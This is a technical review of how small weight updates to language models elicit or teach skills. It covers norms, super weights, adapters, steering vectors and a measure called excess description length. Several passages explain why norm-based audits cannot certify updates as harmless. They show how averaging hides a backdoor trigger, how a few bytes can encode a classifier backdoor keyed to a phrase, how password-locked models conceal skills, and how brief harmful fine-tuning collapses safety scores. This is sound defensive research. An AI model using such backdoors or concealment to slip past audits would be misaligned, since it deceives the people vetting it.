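For a model with 1.5 billion weights, G would have more than 2 × 10¹⁸ entries, but assessing one delta does not require writing them all out. One can compute JΔ for each input and average the squared lengths, which still requires the base model.

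The measure has the same limits as the first-order formula. For the dormant branch, G is zero on all three bases, even though the update has an effect on two of them. Averaging can also hide a backdoor. If a trigger appears in one input out of a million and changes the output there by 100, it adds only 0.1 to the root-mean-square change, and a trigger that isn't among the inputs adds nothing.

Deep networks are typically much more sensitive to weight changes in some directions than in others. *Predicting When Random Low-Dimensional Reparameterizations Train Neural Networks* (Cheng, Eslamian and colleagues, 2026) cites studies of the loss's second derivatives that found a few steep directions and many nearly flat ones. These studies measured the curvature of the loss, not G itself, but they suggest that most random deltas should have little effect. If only k out of P independent directions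 are steep, a random delta has on average k/P of its squared length along them.

### Equal norms in language models

In *Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) compared deltas of equal norm on three models with 7 to 8 billion weights, testing general knowledge, mathematics, coding and safety. When they moved the weights in a random direction, the scores stayed the same up to a certain distance and then collapsed. In the most damaging direction they found, every score had collapsed by the smallest step they plotted.

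Fine-tuning fell between these extremes. On Qwen2.5-7B, Chen and colleagues rescaled three fine-tuning deltas to the norm of the random ones. Safety held up about as well along the delta to an official fine-tuned version as along random directions. It deteriorated sooner along a delta from ordinary instruction data. It collapsed quickly along a delta from ten training steps on harmful examples, while the other scores stayed intact.

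A random delta can have more than fifty times the norm of a working adapter and leave a test score unchanged. Chen and colleagues found, with 99% confidence, that over 90% of random directions left Qwen2.5-7B's safety score unchanged at a noise level of 0.01 per weight. Across about 7.6 billion weights, that noise has a norm of roughly 870. The adapters that passed Aharon and colleagues' audit had norms of at most 16.62.

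A model's outputs can change while its score stays the same. Chen and colleagues scored each answer as right or wrong, and saw the wording change even where the final answer remained correct. When they instead used the probabilities the model assigned to text, the results showed a smooth slope in place of the flat region.

### Changing a single weight

Yu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *The Super Weight in Large Language Models*, found an extreme case of sensitivity in Llama-7B. Setting one weight to zero cut mean accuracy on seven tasks from 70.1% to 35.1%. Perplexity, which is higher when a model predicts text less well, rose from 5.67 to 1,211. When Yu and colleagues kept that weight and set 7,000 other large weights to zero, including some larger ones, accuracy fell only to 69.2% and perplexity rose only to 6.08.

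The weight is in the last matrix of an early MLP layer. It amplifies a large activation into an enormous one, which the residual stream carries through the later layers. Without the weight, this activation shrinks by 75% and the model shifts probability towards common words such as "the". Restoring the activation without the weight brought mean accuracy back to about 50%, so the loss of the activation explains only part of the damage.

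Subramanian and colleagues used the weight positions published by Yu and colleagues to reproduce the collapse in all five models they tried: OLMo-1B, OLMo-7B, Phi-3-mini, Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B. Zeroing between one and six weights in each model raised its perplexity at least several hundredfold. In OLMo-1B, zeroing two weights raised perplexity from 13 to 47,951.

Subramanian and colleagues also zeroed the two largest weights of the same kind of matrix in five other models, with no measurable effect. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, where the largest weights measure about 1.20, perplexity stayed at 12.21. The largest weights in OLMo-1B measure 0.83, so the delta that wrecked that model had a norm of at most about 1.17, smaller than the harmless Qwen delta's. The five models may still have super weights elsewhere, since Yu and colleagues locate them by spikes in the activations rather than by size.

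Such a delta is small in every sense in the table, but it only destroys ability. Its effect also depends on the base model. The super weight that Yu and colleagues list for Llama 2 7B is in a different layer from Llama-7B's, so a delta that targets one model's super weight would not change the other's.

### Very small and very large deltas

A delta of zeros has no effect on any base. If a delta is much larger than the base in every weight, the combined weights θ + Δ are nearly equal to Δ, so one can study the delta by running it alone as a model.

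In the one-unit ReLU network at x = 1, adding (100, 100) to the base (1, 1) gives 101 × 101 = 10,201, and adding it to (−3, 2) gives 97 × 102 = 9,894. The delta alone gives 10,000, so ignoring the base causes an error of at most about 2%.

A LoRA adapter can't reach this extreme, however large its norm. A rank-8 adapter on a matrix with 4,096 inputs adds nothing along 4,088 independent input directions, where the base matrix alone determines the output. The adapter also leaves many of the base's other weights unchanged. Practical adapters therefore lie between the two limits, where the effect depends on both the delta and the base.

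### Can a small norm certify a delta as harmless?

A safety check based on the norm would need a guarantee of the form

size of the effect ≤ L × norm of the delta

A number L that makes this true is called a Lipschitz bound, but no single L works for every base model. In the dormant-branch network, a delta of norm 0.1 can produce any slope, depending on the base's weight c.

The base's weights determine L. In the two-matrix network W₂W₁x, a delta Δ₁ to W₁ changes the output by W₂Δ₁x. The size of that change is at most the product of the norm of Δ₁, the length of x, and the largest factor by which W₂ can stretch a vector. With more layers, the simplest bound multiplies the layers' stretching factors together. Thirty-two layers that can each double a vector's length give a factor of about 4.3 billion, even if no real input doubles in length at every layer.

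Newhouse, Hess and colleagues show how loose such bounds become in *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds* (2025). Ordinary self-attention has no finite bound over all inputs, so they modified the attention layers and trained transformers with 145 million weights under limits on each matrix. A model with a bound below 10 predicted 21.2% of tokens correctly, but the bound had to rise to 10²⁶⁴ to match an ordinary model's 39.4%.

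That figure limits the response to changes in the input, but it is closely linked to the bound for changes in the weights, because a change to an early layer's weights reaches the output through the later layers. With L = 10²⁶⁴, a delta would need a norm under 10⁻²⁶⁶ to guarantee an effect below 0.01, which is far below the smallest positive number in 32-bit format. The model's actual behaviour was far from the worst case. Its largest activation on a batch of 393,000 tokens was 160, compared with 148,480 in the ordinary model. Tighter methods exist, but the exact constant is computationally hard to find.

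Chen and colleagues add random noise to the weights and average a test score over the noise, which avoids multiplying across layers. For scores between 0 and 1 and noise of size σ per weight, the averaged score satisfies the inequality with L = 1/(√(2π)σ). This L doesn't depend on the base model, but the averaged score does, and so does the gap between it and the score without noise.

Chen and colleagues use σ = 0.003 for Qwen2.5-7B, which makes L about 133. Beyond a norm of 0.0075, the guarantee allows the score to fall from 1 to 0. Even the near-zero coding adapter that Aharon and colleagues found has a norm of 0.02, which would be too large to certify. Chen and colleagues call the guarantee loose and also give a sharper version. Starting from an averaged score of 0.9, that version guarantees a score above 0.5 only up to a norm of about 0.0038.

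The bound is so strict because it has to hold for every delta of a given norm, including one in the most damaging direction. Random noise of 0.003 per weight usually does no harm in this model, even though its norm is about 260.

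## Eliciting what the base holds and teaching what it lacks

A 26-byte file holds about 26 letters of English. If a delta that small makes a base model solve mathematics problems it used to get wrong, the delta can't contain the arithmetic or the English, so the base must already hold nearly everything the solutions need. This kind of fine-tuning is elicitation, which brings out a latent capability, something the base's weights can compute but its ordinary outputs don't show. Teaching instead uses the delta to store content or rules that the base lacks.

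Measuring program length in bits makes the distinction more exact. Let K(s) be the length of the shortest program that performs a skill s, and let K(s | θ) be the length of the shortest program that performs it given the base weights θ. The base contributes the difference, K(s) − K(s | θ). The smaller K(s | θ) is compared with K(s), the more the fine-tuning elicits the skill rather than teaching it.

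Nobody can compute these lengths exactly, but any delta that works sets an upper limit on the second one:

K(s | θ) ≤ bits in the delta + c

where c is the length of the code that unpacks the delta and runs the combined model. The limit is useful in one direction only. A small delta that produces a complex skill proves that most of the skill's content comes from the base. A large delta proves nothing, because a smaller one might have done the same job. The skill also has to be complex. A delta that makes a classifier answer "benign" to everything is small too, but that behaviour takes few bits with or without a base.

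Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026) point out in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* that a latent capability and an absent one can give the same scores before fine-tuning, so testing the base model's outputs does not settle whether the model already has the capability. Earlier researchers created such cases deliberately with password-locked models, which are trained to show a skill only when the prompt contains a password.

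### Excess description length

Donoway and colleagues measure, in bits, how much predictive information a model takes from its training data. Their measure relies on a link between prediction and compression. If a model gives the correct label a probability p, an ideal code based on the model's predictions needs −log₂ p bits for that label. A label given probability 1/4 needs 2 bits, and one given probability 1 needs none. This code length is also the usual training loss.

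They explain the measure using two people, Alice and Bob, who have identical copies of the base model and have agreed on a training procedure. Both have the training inputs, but only Alice has the labels.

1. Alice encodes the first label with the current model's predictions and sends the code to Bob.
2. Bob decodes it with his own copy, which makes the same predictions.
3. Both train on that example, so their copies stay identical.
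4. They repeat these steps for every remaining example.

At the end Bob has the trained model, although Alice never sent him any weights. Some of the bits she sent describe noise that even the trained model could not have predicted. Subtracting that part gives the excess description length, or EDL:

EDL = [ℓ(θ₀; x₁, y₁) + … + ℓ(θₙ₋₁; xₙ, yₙ)] − n·L_test(θ*)

Here ℓ(θᵢ₋₁; xᵢ, yᵢ) is the model's loss on the i-th label before it has trained on that label. L_test(θ*) is the final model's average loss per label on new examples.

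If the labels are coin flips, each one takes 1 bit to encode during training and each new one still takes 1 bit afterwards, so the EDL is zero however long training lasts. But the EDL can be negative if the model memorises the flips and becomes overconfident about new ones. Donoway and colleagues prove that the expected EDL is never negative if no training step raises the expected loss on new data.

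In one of their toy models, called hypothesis collapse, a learner starts with several equally likely rules, and one example eliminates all but one of them. Suppose a base model can give the capital, currency, main language and continent of any country, and the training task asks for one of the four without specifying which. Given the input "Japan", the model assigns each of the four answers a probability of 1/4, so encoding the label "Tokyo" takes 2 bits. That label identifies the rule. The model then answers correctly for every country, so later labels take no more bits and the EDL stays at 2 bits.

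A single yes-or-no label can remove more than one bit of uncertainty. If 1,024 rules are equally likely and only one of them predicts "yes" for the first input, a "yes" provides 10 bits of information and identifies the rule. Such labels are rare, and on average a yes-or-no label still provides at most one bit.

We can compare the country task with a table that randomly assigns one of four answers to each of the 26 letters. No base model could know this table in advance. An ideal learner has to see each letter once and learns 2 bits from each, or 52 bits in all. If each example shows a random letter, seeing all 26 takes about 100 examples on average.

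| Training examples | EDL for the country task, in bits | EDL for the random table, in bits |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0.08 |
| 8 | 2 | 2.3 |
| 50 | 2 | 31 |
| 200 | 2 | 52 |

For the country task, the EDL per example falls from the start. For the table, it rises to about 0.6 bits at 50 examples and then falls, because early examples teach the learner little about letters it hasn't seen. Donoway and colleagues treat an accelerating phase like this as a sign of teaching, at least when a task has many separate parts. They call their toy models conceptual illustrations and leave the empirical tests to a companion paper.

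The EDL can jump because the model has learned a format rather than the skill. For instance, if every answer has to begin with "The answer is", the model learns that phrase within a few examples. Donoway and colleagues therefore recommend scoring only the answer itself.

EDL depends on the base. If Alice and Bob start from a base that has learned no geography, the same labels take far more bits to encode, because the model has to learn every capital separately. EDL leaves out anything the inputs or the training procedure contribute, since Bob has both from the beginning. It also doesn't measure the size of the delta, so training on the country task might change billions of weights while the model absorbs 2 bits.

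### How few trained numbers are enough

The number of trained parameters gives a cruder limit, but it is easy to measure. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* (2025) reports that training only 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters recovered up to half of the performance gap between a pretrained model and a fully fine-tuned one. Training thousands to tens of thousands recovered 95% of it. A logistic curve fitted the relation between the number of trained parameters and the share of the gap recovered, across task formats, subject areas and model families.

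The parameters were chosen at random, so their positions carry no information about the task. At 16 bits each, 100 values hold at most 1,600 bits, as much as 200 characters of text. "Up to half" is the best case, though, and closing the other half of the gap took far more parameters. The paper suggests that the shape of the curve might help distinguish elicitation from teaching, and an auditor could also apply this idea to an unfamiliar model.

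Morris and colleagues turn their 13 trained numbers into a weight delta with the following update, which they call TinyLoRA:

W′ = W + UΣ(v₁P₁ + … + v_uP_u)Vᵀ

U, Σ and V come from the singular value decomposition of the base matrix W, of which the main experiments keep only the two strongest components. Each P is a fixed random 2 × 2 matrix. Training adjusts only the numbers v, and groups of matrices share them, which keeps the number of trained parameters low. The update responds only to the part of the input that lies along the two directions W amplifies most, and its output lies along the two matching output directions.

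These 26 bytes don't even determine the delta, as an ordinary LoRA file does, because they would produce a different delta on a base with different U, Σ and V.

The paper's abstract describes the base as the 8B size of Qwen2.5, but the experiments with 13 numbers used Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. After training, this model scored 91% on GSM8K, a set of mathematics word problems. Its gain is less clear because the paper reports two different scores for the untrained model. The score is 76% in the text but 88.2% in a results table, which takes its base scores from another paper and lists 76.0% for the smaller 3B model. The gain is 15 points by the first figure and under 4 by the second.

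Harder problems leave more room for improvement. Averaged over six mathematics benchmarks, training 13 numbers raised the 7B model's score from 40.3 to 50.1, and full fine-tuning raised it to 55.2. Training the 13 numbers produced about two-thirds of the gain from full fine-tuning.

#### Reinforcement learning and supervised training

The 91% came from reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model writes its own solutions and training reinforces those that reach the right answer. Morris and colleagues also tried supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model to reproduce written solutions. This reached 83% with 13 numbers and 84% with 120, whereas RL reached 95% with 120. They estimate that supervised training needs an update 100 to 1,000 times larger to match RL.

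Their explanation is a hypothesis. Supervised training teaches the model to predict every token of a written solution, so the update has to encode the wording and layout as well as whatever makes the solution correct. The data doesn't separate the two. In RL, the useful information is in the reward, which carries at most one bit for each solution marked right or wrong. The GSM8K run used 7,500 problems, with four solutions per problem and three passes through the data, so its rewards carried at most 90,000 bits in total.

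RL also favours elicitation because the formula for the weight update multiplies each solution's contribution by its reward. If every solution is wrong and earns zero, the update is zero too, so training can get started only if the base already solves some of the problems some of the time.

The larger supervised updates reflect what the training method forces an update to store. They are not evidence that the base lacked the skill, because both sets of runs used the same base and task.

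Exactly what the base held is uncertain. Morris and colleagues suggest that the base already had the knowledge and only its style had to change, perhaps towards longer solutions. They also found that Qwen models needed about a tenth as many trained parameters as Llama models to reach the same performance. They connect this with reports that Qwen's pretraining may have included similar problems. If it did, some of the base's apparent skill might be memory of problems much like those in the test. All their experiments were in mathematics, and they leave open whether other subjects behave the same way.

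#### The size of the base

Larger base models can be improved with smaller updates. On the same six benchmarks, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct achieved about 29% of the gain from full fine-tuning with 16 trained parameters, while the 7B model achieved about 66% with 13. Morris and colleagues found that the smallest updates improved only the larger models they tried, and that larger models needed fewer trained parameters to come within 5% of the best performance.

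A larger model may hold more of the skill before the update. It also lets the same few trained parameters affect more weights, and the experiments don't separate these two explanations. Either way, a number of trained parameters that is ample for one base can be nearly useless on a smaller model from the same family.

### One constant vector per layer

Restricting the number of trained parameters limits how much an update can contain. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *On Potentiality and Actuality of Foundation Models*, instead restrict the kind of computation an update can do. They reason that if fine-tuning only selects a skill, it can make the same change to the activations for every input.

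Let F(x) be the change that fine-tuning makes to the activation at one layer on input x. They split it into two parts:

F(x) = F̄ + F̃(x)

F̄, the shared part, is the average change over all inputs, and F̃(x) is what remains for each input. Suppose fine-tuning changes the activation by (3, 1) on one input and by (3, −1) on another. The shared part is (3, 0), and the input-specific parts are (0, 1) and (0, −1). The average squared length of the change is 10, and the shared part accounts for 9 of that, or 90%.

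The same split works inside a LoRA adapter. If z(x) is the activation that enters an adapted matrix and μ is its average over inputs, the adapter adds

ΔWz(x) = ΔWμ + ΔW(z(x) − μ)

where ΔWμ is the same vector for every input.

Gröger and colleagues trained rank-8 adapters on 18 models with 0.5 to 27 billion weights. The training covered 17 reasoning and knowledge tasks and 9 behaviours, such as answering in French or like a pirate. On the tasks, the shared part of the change in activations accounted for 83% of the change's squared length.

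That figure is weaker evidence than it looks, because activations for different inputs already resemble one another, so even a random adapter pushes them in similar directions. The changes trained adapters made to activations on the tasks had an average cosine of 0.91 with their own shared part (1 means exactly the same direction), but adapters with random weights reached 0.84.

More informative evidence comes from interventions in which Gröger and colleagues replaced the adapter's output at every matrix with the constant vector ΔWμ. The model kept 85% of its accuracy gain on the tasks and 86% of its gain on the behaviours. Results were similar for models without instruction tuning. Updates trained without the rank limit relied somewhat less on the shared part, which kept 69% of their gain on style traits such as French, compared with 87% for LoRA.

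Removing only the constant vector left 61% of the gain on the tasks, and two other ways of removing the shared part left 75% and 84%. So the shared part is usually sufficient for the tasks but not necessary. The style traits depended on it more, keeping only 33% without it.

The result also depends on which prompt tokens the average covers. Gröger and colleagues took μ at the last token of the prompt, when the model is about to answer. With an average over all prompt tokens, the constant vector kept 70% of the gain on the tasks, and removing it left 93% of the gain. It also matters when the adapter is active. In six generation tasks, an adapter active only while the model read the prompt kept 83% of its gain, compared with 12% for one active only while the model wrote the answer.

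#### Training the constant directly

Gröger and colleagues then trained the constant vectors from scratch. Their shift adapter adds a learned vector to the residual stream after each layer, and each vector stays the same for every token of every input. For Qwen2.5-1.5B, the adapter has 43,008 parameters, compared with 9.2 million for a rank-8 LoRA.

Averaged over the 18 models and 17 tasks, the base model scored 0.620, the rank-8 LoRA 0.745 and the shift adapter 0.746. Full fine-tuning with the same number of training steps as the LoRA scored 0.718. The two adapters also solved largely the same problems. When one newly solved a question, the other did too 82% of the time, compared with the 51% expected if their gains were independent. Two training runs of the same method overlapped about as much.

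The shift adapter does not match the LoRA on every test. On AxBench, which tests whether a model can work 500 different concepts into its answers, the LoRA scored 0.914 and the shift adapter 0.867.

A constant vector can lead to different answers for different inputs because later layers combine it with activations that vary. Suppose a unit in a later layer of the base outputs 10·max(0, h − 5), and the vector adds 3 to h. If h was 1, it becomes 4, which is still below the base's threshold of 5, so the output stays at zero. If h was 4, it becomes 7, which is above the threshold, and the output rises from 0 to 20.

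The vector must have roughly the right length and direction. Across the nine behaviours, at least 90% of the gain remained when Gröger and colleagues scaled the trained vector by a factor of 0.80 to 1.34, or rotated it by up to 34 degrees. At least half remained when they scaled it by a factor of 0.61 to 1.86, or rotated it by up to 50 degrees.

These limits are connected, because rotating a vector by 50 degrees leaves cos 50° = 0.64 of its length along the original direction, close to the lower length limit of 0.61. Gröger and colleagues found that this component is a better predictor of how much of the behaviour survives than length or angle alone. Rotation in some directions weakens the behaviour sooner, however. Turning one trait's vector towards another trait's halved the gain after only 26 degrees.

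Lengthening a trained vector can weaken its effect. On four style traits, doubling the vector cut the average score from 0.434 to 0.140, and quadrupling it removed the effect altogether. The first-order formula predicts that the effect would double and quadruple.

The vectors that work for one behaviour also form a connected region. On the straight line between vectors from two separate training runs, the worst-performing point kept a median of 99% of the gain. The vectors for different behaviours form similar patterns in different models, which is relevant to whether an update can transfer from one base model to another.

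### Before pretraining has formed the skill

If a constant vector only brings out skills the base model already has, it should fail on a base model that hasn't yet acquired the skill. Gröger and colleagues tested this on OLMo-2-7B, whose developer publishes checkpoints (copies of the weights saved at different stages of training).

After 9 billion tokens of pretraining, the shift adapter raised average accuracy on three text-classification tasks from 0.57 to 0.86, and the LoRA raised it to 0.88. On science questions and expert-level questions, neither adapter did better on average than always giving the most common answer, even at 105 billion tokens. By 449 billion tokens, both adapters beat that baseline in every task except algebra word problems.

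The two adapters mostly failed and succeeded together, so we can learn little about constant vectors in particular from those results. Their results differed in a second experiment, in which Gröger and colleagues trained adapters to make the model answer in 42 languages with their own non-Latin scripts, such as Thai and Bengali. They counted a language as a success if its script appeared in most of 40 answers to new questions. The table shows the number of successes out of 42, over three training runs.

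| What they added to the base | Base after 9 billion tokens | Base after 105 billion tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Full rank-8 LoRA | 40 to 42 | 42 |
| Only the LoRA's shared part | 0 | 37 to 40 |
| The LoRA without its shared part | 0 | 0 |
| Shift adapter | 7 or 8 | 38 to 41 |
| Random vector of the same length | 0 | 0 |

At 9 billion tokens, the LoRA needed both of its parts to work, but at 105 billion a constant produced nearly all of the effect. The architecture and the training answers were the same at both checkpoints, so the difference comes from the base's weights.

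Gröger and colleagues conclude that the capability a constant vector can bring out forms between the two checkpoints, and that the early LoRA succeeds by adding what the base lacks. The first conclusion fits the table well, but the second is less certain. In a related run, two demonstrations in the prompt got the 9-billion-token model to produce 16 of the 42 scripts with no change to its weights, while a shift adapter produced only five or six. Some of the capability was therefore present before a constant vector could bring it out. The test also counts characters, not correct sentences, so it is a low bar for having the skill.

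A linear readout is a weighted sum of a model's activations, fitted to predict the right answer. It can test what the base already holds before anyone trains an adapter. Gröger and colleagues tried six rules for mapping a list of made-up words to one of three answers, on four models. Across all 24 combinations, the shift adapter learned only rules that a readout of the unadapted base could recover. It learned to map the first letter to an answer, but not to count vowels.

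Under the vowel rule, the correct answer is the number of vowels modulo 3, so guessing scores 0.33. The shift adapter scored 0.37 on Llama-3.2-3B and 0.36 on Qwen2.5-1.5B, while a rank-64 LoRA scored 0.55 and 0.52. The LoRA, which can respond differently to each input, had begun to teach the model a rule that the base did not represent in readable form.

### Tables that the update has to carry

Two of the nine behaviours clearly require teaching. The cipher replaces the first letter of the input according to an arbitrary key, and the lookup task assigns an unrelated word to each first letter. The base can't contain either key, so the update has to supply both. With only its shared part, the LoRA kept 84% of its gain on the cipher and 64% on the lookup task, the lowest of any benchmark in the study.

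A shift adapter trained directly on such a table can nevertheless store it. On larger random tables, it answered 99 of 100 entries, 205 of 250 and 216 of 300, but only 115 of 500. A rank-1 LoRA answered 95% of the largest table. The shift vector has ample room for a couple of hundred entries, since its 43,008 numbers for Qwen2.5-1.5B take up about 86 kilobytes at 16 bits each.

A constant vector can carry content of its own, so the earlier results, where such a vector was enough for a task, do not by themselves prove that the base model held everything the task needed.

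Under Gröger and colleagues' working definition, a constant vector brings out a capacity if it works on unseen inputs, and memorises if it works only on its training items. When they trained a shift adapter on 8 of the 26 lookup letters, it answered 28% of prompts with those letters and 0.1% of prompts with the other 18. When they trained one on 8 examples of a style trait, it achieved 59% of the gain from 80 examples, measured on instructions it had never seen.

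One update can both elicit what the base holds and teach what it lacks. Gröger and colleagues trained 24 shift adapters, each on a different table with the same 50 keys, and averaged them, which leaves mainly what the tables have in common. With that average in place, they trained a second vector on the entries of a new table. With only the average, the model looked something up and invented an entry in 98% of answers. With only the second vector, it still wrote ordinary text. With both, it returned the entries of whichever table the second vector stored 99% of the time.

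The base model provides the ability to look things up, the average activates that ability, and the second vector contains the table entries. The separation is imperfect. When the average came from 24 other tables, the success rate fell to 77%, and to 34% on one model.

### Random changes that improve a model

The updates so far all came from training, but Gan and Isola (2026), in *Neural Thickets*, find useful updates without it. Gröger and colleagues describe the method as adding random noise to every weight of a pretrained model, testing many noisy copies on a task, and keeping the best, which Gan and Isola call experts. Gan and Isola report that when the model is large, a substantial share of these random changes improve performance.

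Such an update can have a considerable norm but takes very few bits to specify. Anyone with the base model and the same random number generator can reconstruct it from the number of the chosen copy, which takes about 8 bits if there are 300 copies.

Gröger and colleagues repeated the search on their 18 models, with 300 noisy copies at each of several noise levels. They scored each copy on 32 items, kept the best 20 and scored those again on 64 new items. A copy counted as an expert only if it gained at least 0.10 and still wrote fluently.

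On GSM8K, some noisy copies of 12 of the 18 models became experts. On average, 20% of the retested copies qualified, but the share ranged from 87% in two Qwen models to 3% or less in ten others. On the nine behaviours, the average was 1.3%. No copy of any model became an expert at answering in French or like a pirate.

The proposed explanation is that the experts are chance hits on the region where a behaviour appears. If so, a wider region should contain more of them. This matches the search results, which include an expert for 17% of the model-behaviour pairs with the widest regions and for none of those with the narrowest.

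Another explanation does not require such regions. Noise makes the copies answer differently, and selection keeps those whose differences happened to help. If the selected copies then vote on each answer, voting also removes some of their separate errors. Gröger and colleagues scored copies one at a time, so voting does not affect their figures, and the retest on new items removes the simplest kind of luck. Some sampling error remains, since a score of about 70% on 64 items has a standard error of nearly 6 percentage points.

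Gröger and colleagues found that the change in an expert's activations had a median cosine of 0.23 with the change a trained shift adapter makes. Of the problems an expert newly solved, the trained adapter solved 1.36 times as many as chance would predict. These results support only a partial overlap, although Gröger and colleagues say the two arrive at the same state. Some noisy copies may improve in other ways, for instance by abandoning an answer format that the scoring rejects.

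### What the size of an update leaves open

A tiny update that produces a complex skill shows that the base supplied most of the information, but the base may not have contained the complete skill. It might have had arithmetic, English and a tendency to work in steps, and the update made them work together. Or the update might have suppressed a habit that got in the way, such as answering too soon. K(s | θ) is small in all these cases, so telling them apart requires examining the circuits involved.

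Updates to randomly chosen parameters recovered up to half the fine-tuning gap, so the position of an update doesn't show where the skill is.

A few bytes can also teach something important. The trigger phrase in Lelle's poisoned classifier, "per RFC 8472 section 3.2", is 24 characters long and would fit in a 26-byte update. The base can already produce the label "benign", so a backdoor only needs to add the condition for producing it.

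## What small updates switch on inside the base

The number of values adjusted in training limits how much a delta can contain, but doesn't show which parts of the base the delta acts on. To find out, researchers compare the base's activations with the combined model's. They often conclude that fine-tuning switched on a circuit the base already had. A circuit is a group of components, such as attention heads or MLP units, that together do one job.

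That conclusion makes three claims, and each needs its own test:

1. Presence: the base contains the component, which does the same job there whenever it is active.
2. Triggering: a prompt or a direct change to the activations can make the base show the behaviour through that component, without the delta.
3. Removal: taking the component out of the combined model takes the behaviour away.

The toy network's dormant branch, with b = −0.05 and c = 20, passes all three tests. The weight c is the same before and after the update. Forcing max(0, b) to 0.05 while the base runs makes the output 2x without changing any weights. Setting c to zero in the combined model returns the output to x.

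Real networks can pass these tests for uninteresting reasons. A direction in the residual stream is only a list of numbers, so it exists in any model whose stream has the right width. To pass the presence test, the base model has to write along that direction on some inputs, and its later layers have to use it in the same way.

Researchers usually test triggering by steering, adding a multiple of a chosen vector to the activations while the model runs. Adding a large enough vector in almost any direction disturbs a model, so they need to compare the result with the effect of random vectors. A vector trained for the purpose can also carry content of its own, as Gröger and colleagues' lookup tables did.

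Removal has a different weakness. A component that the delta built from nothing would pass that test as easily as one the base supplied.

*Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms* (2024), an early comparison of circuits, studied entity tracking, the ability to keep track of which thing is where in a text. It identified the attention heads that Llama-7B uses for this task and checked whether the same heads explained the better performance of three fine-tuned versions. Vicuna-7B used roughly the same circuit. The circuit passes the presence test in all three models, but fine-tuning added to it in Goat-7B and FLoat-7B, which needed additional components to reach their full performance.

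### A direction that causes backtracking in only one of two models

Reasoning models often backtrack, which means they drop a line of thought, typically with the word "Wait", and try another. In *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models*, Ward, Lin and colleagues (2025) studied where this behaviour comes from in DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B. DeepSeek fine-tuned this model from Llama-3.1-8B on solutions written by its larger reasoning model, R1.

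They found a direction in the base as follows.

1. The distilled model wrote solutions to 300 prompts, and GPT-4o marked the sentences that backtracked.
2. The base model read the same solutions, and Ward and colleagues recorded its residual stream at layer 10.
3. They averaged the base's activations from about 13 to 8 tokens before each backtracking sentence and subtracted the average over the solutions as a whole.

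A second vector, computed from the distilled model's own activations, had a cosine of about 0.74 with the first, whereas two random directions in a stream of 4,096 numbers would usually have a cosine within a few hundredths of zero.

Adding the base model's vector to the distilled model made it write "wait" and "hmm" more often, about as effectively as adding the distilled model's own vector. The effect was larger than that of random noise or of vectors for other kinds of reasoning step. Neither model's vector made the base model backtrack. The base model's vector doesn't directly raise the score of words such as "wait" in the final matrix, so the distilled model's later layers must be responding to it in some less direct way.

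Adding a constant vector at one layer is a very small update, of the same kind as Gröger and colleagues' shift adapter. Llama-3.1-8B and its distilled version are therefore two bases for the same delta, which causes backtracking in only one of them. The argument against a universal delta-only detector requires such a pair, and these two models are a real and closely related example.

The same result complicates the idea that the behaviour was already in the base. The base writes along this direction shortly before the points where the distilled model backtracks, but it uses the signal for some other, unknown purpose. The direction therefore passes only half of the presence test, and it fails the triggering test. Ward and colleagues report no removal test. They conclude that fine-tuning repurposed a representation already in the base as an input to a new circuit.

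Even in the distilled model, this direction is only part of the mechanism. It is active throughout ordinary text, and backtracking sometimes occurs without it. Random noise also made the model write "Wait" more often, which suggests that the distilled model is prone to backtrack when anything disturbs it. The study covers one pair of models and measures backtracking by counting keywords. Ward and colleagues checked the sentences the keywords picked out and found that about 83% were real backtracking.

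#### Reasoning steps that the base can already perform

Whether steering can make a base model reason seems to depend on how developers trained its reasoning counterpart. In *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025) studied nine pairs of base and reasoning models. For each pair, they sorted the reasoning model's sentences into 5 to 15 kinds of step, such as checking a result, and trained a steering vector for each kind in the base model.

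They then let the base model write the solutions, adding a vector wherever the reasoning model would have chosen a different next token. The reasoning model's activations determined which vector to add. For models trained by reinforcement learning, this recovered about 76% of the gap between the base and reasoning models on mathematics tests, with steering on only 5 to 12% of tokens. For distilled models, which learned by imitating written solutions, it recovered 11%. The two smallest distilled pairs recovered essentially nothing, and one of them is the Llama pair in which steering never produced backtracking.

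The 76% is good evidence for triggering, though the reasoning model still decided when to steer. Venhoff and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning mainly teaches a model when to use skills it already has, while distillation adds new ones. The claim about distillation is weaker, because one fixed vector for each kind of step may fail to bring out a skill that the base has. But it fits Morris and colleagues' finding that supervised training needed much larger updates than reinforcement learning for a similar gain.

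### A rank-1 adapter for reasoning

The distilled Llama differs from its base throughout the network, which makes it hard to say which changes matter. In *Rank-1 LoRAs Encode Interpretable Reasoning Signals*, Ward, Riechers and Shai (2025) kept the change small by training only a rank-1 LoRA on every attention and MLP matrix of Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct. They trained it on 1,000 reasoning traces from DeepSeek R1 and compared it with a full fine-tune.

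| Benchmark | Base | Rank-1 LoRA | Full fine-tune | Share of the gap recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME'24 (competition mathematics) | 23.3% | 50.0% | 60.0% | 73% |
| MATH500 (mathematics problems) | 83.4% | 91.0% | 92.2% | 86% |
| GPQA-Diamond (expert science questions) | 49.0% | 58.1% | 59.1% | 90% |

The AIME scores amount to 7, 15 and 18 correct answers out of 30, so one more correct answer would have raised the recovered share by 9 points. The adapter has less than 0.03% as many trainable parameters as the base, but that is still nearly 10 million, which leaves ample room for new content.

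For each matrix, a rank-1 adapter has one input direction, a, and one output direction, b, and it computes one number per token, a·x. *Interpretable sparse fine-tuning with TopKLoRA enables faithful circuit discovery* (2026), which describes a sparse variant of LoRA, calls these the condition direction and the steering direction. The adapter therefore works like a set of steering vectors whose strengths depend on the input. The Qwen adapter has 448 such pairs, 192 in MLP layers and 256 in attention layers.

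Ward and colleagues recorded these 448 numbers while the combined model processed the training texts, and had a language model describe what each one responded to. One responded to the word "Wait", another to single-letter variables and exponents in mathematics, and another to the position numbers in molecule names. The researchers chose these examples because they were easy to interpret, but only 22% of the 448 had one clear meaning, about the same as for individual MLP neurons in the base. The adapter's components responded more often than those neurons to answers, problem instructions, mathematical symbols and the language of reasoning.

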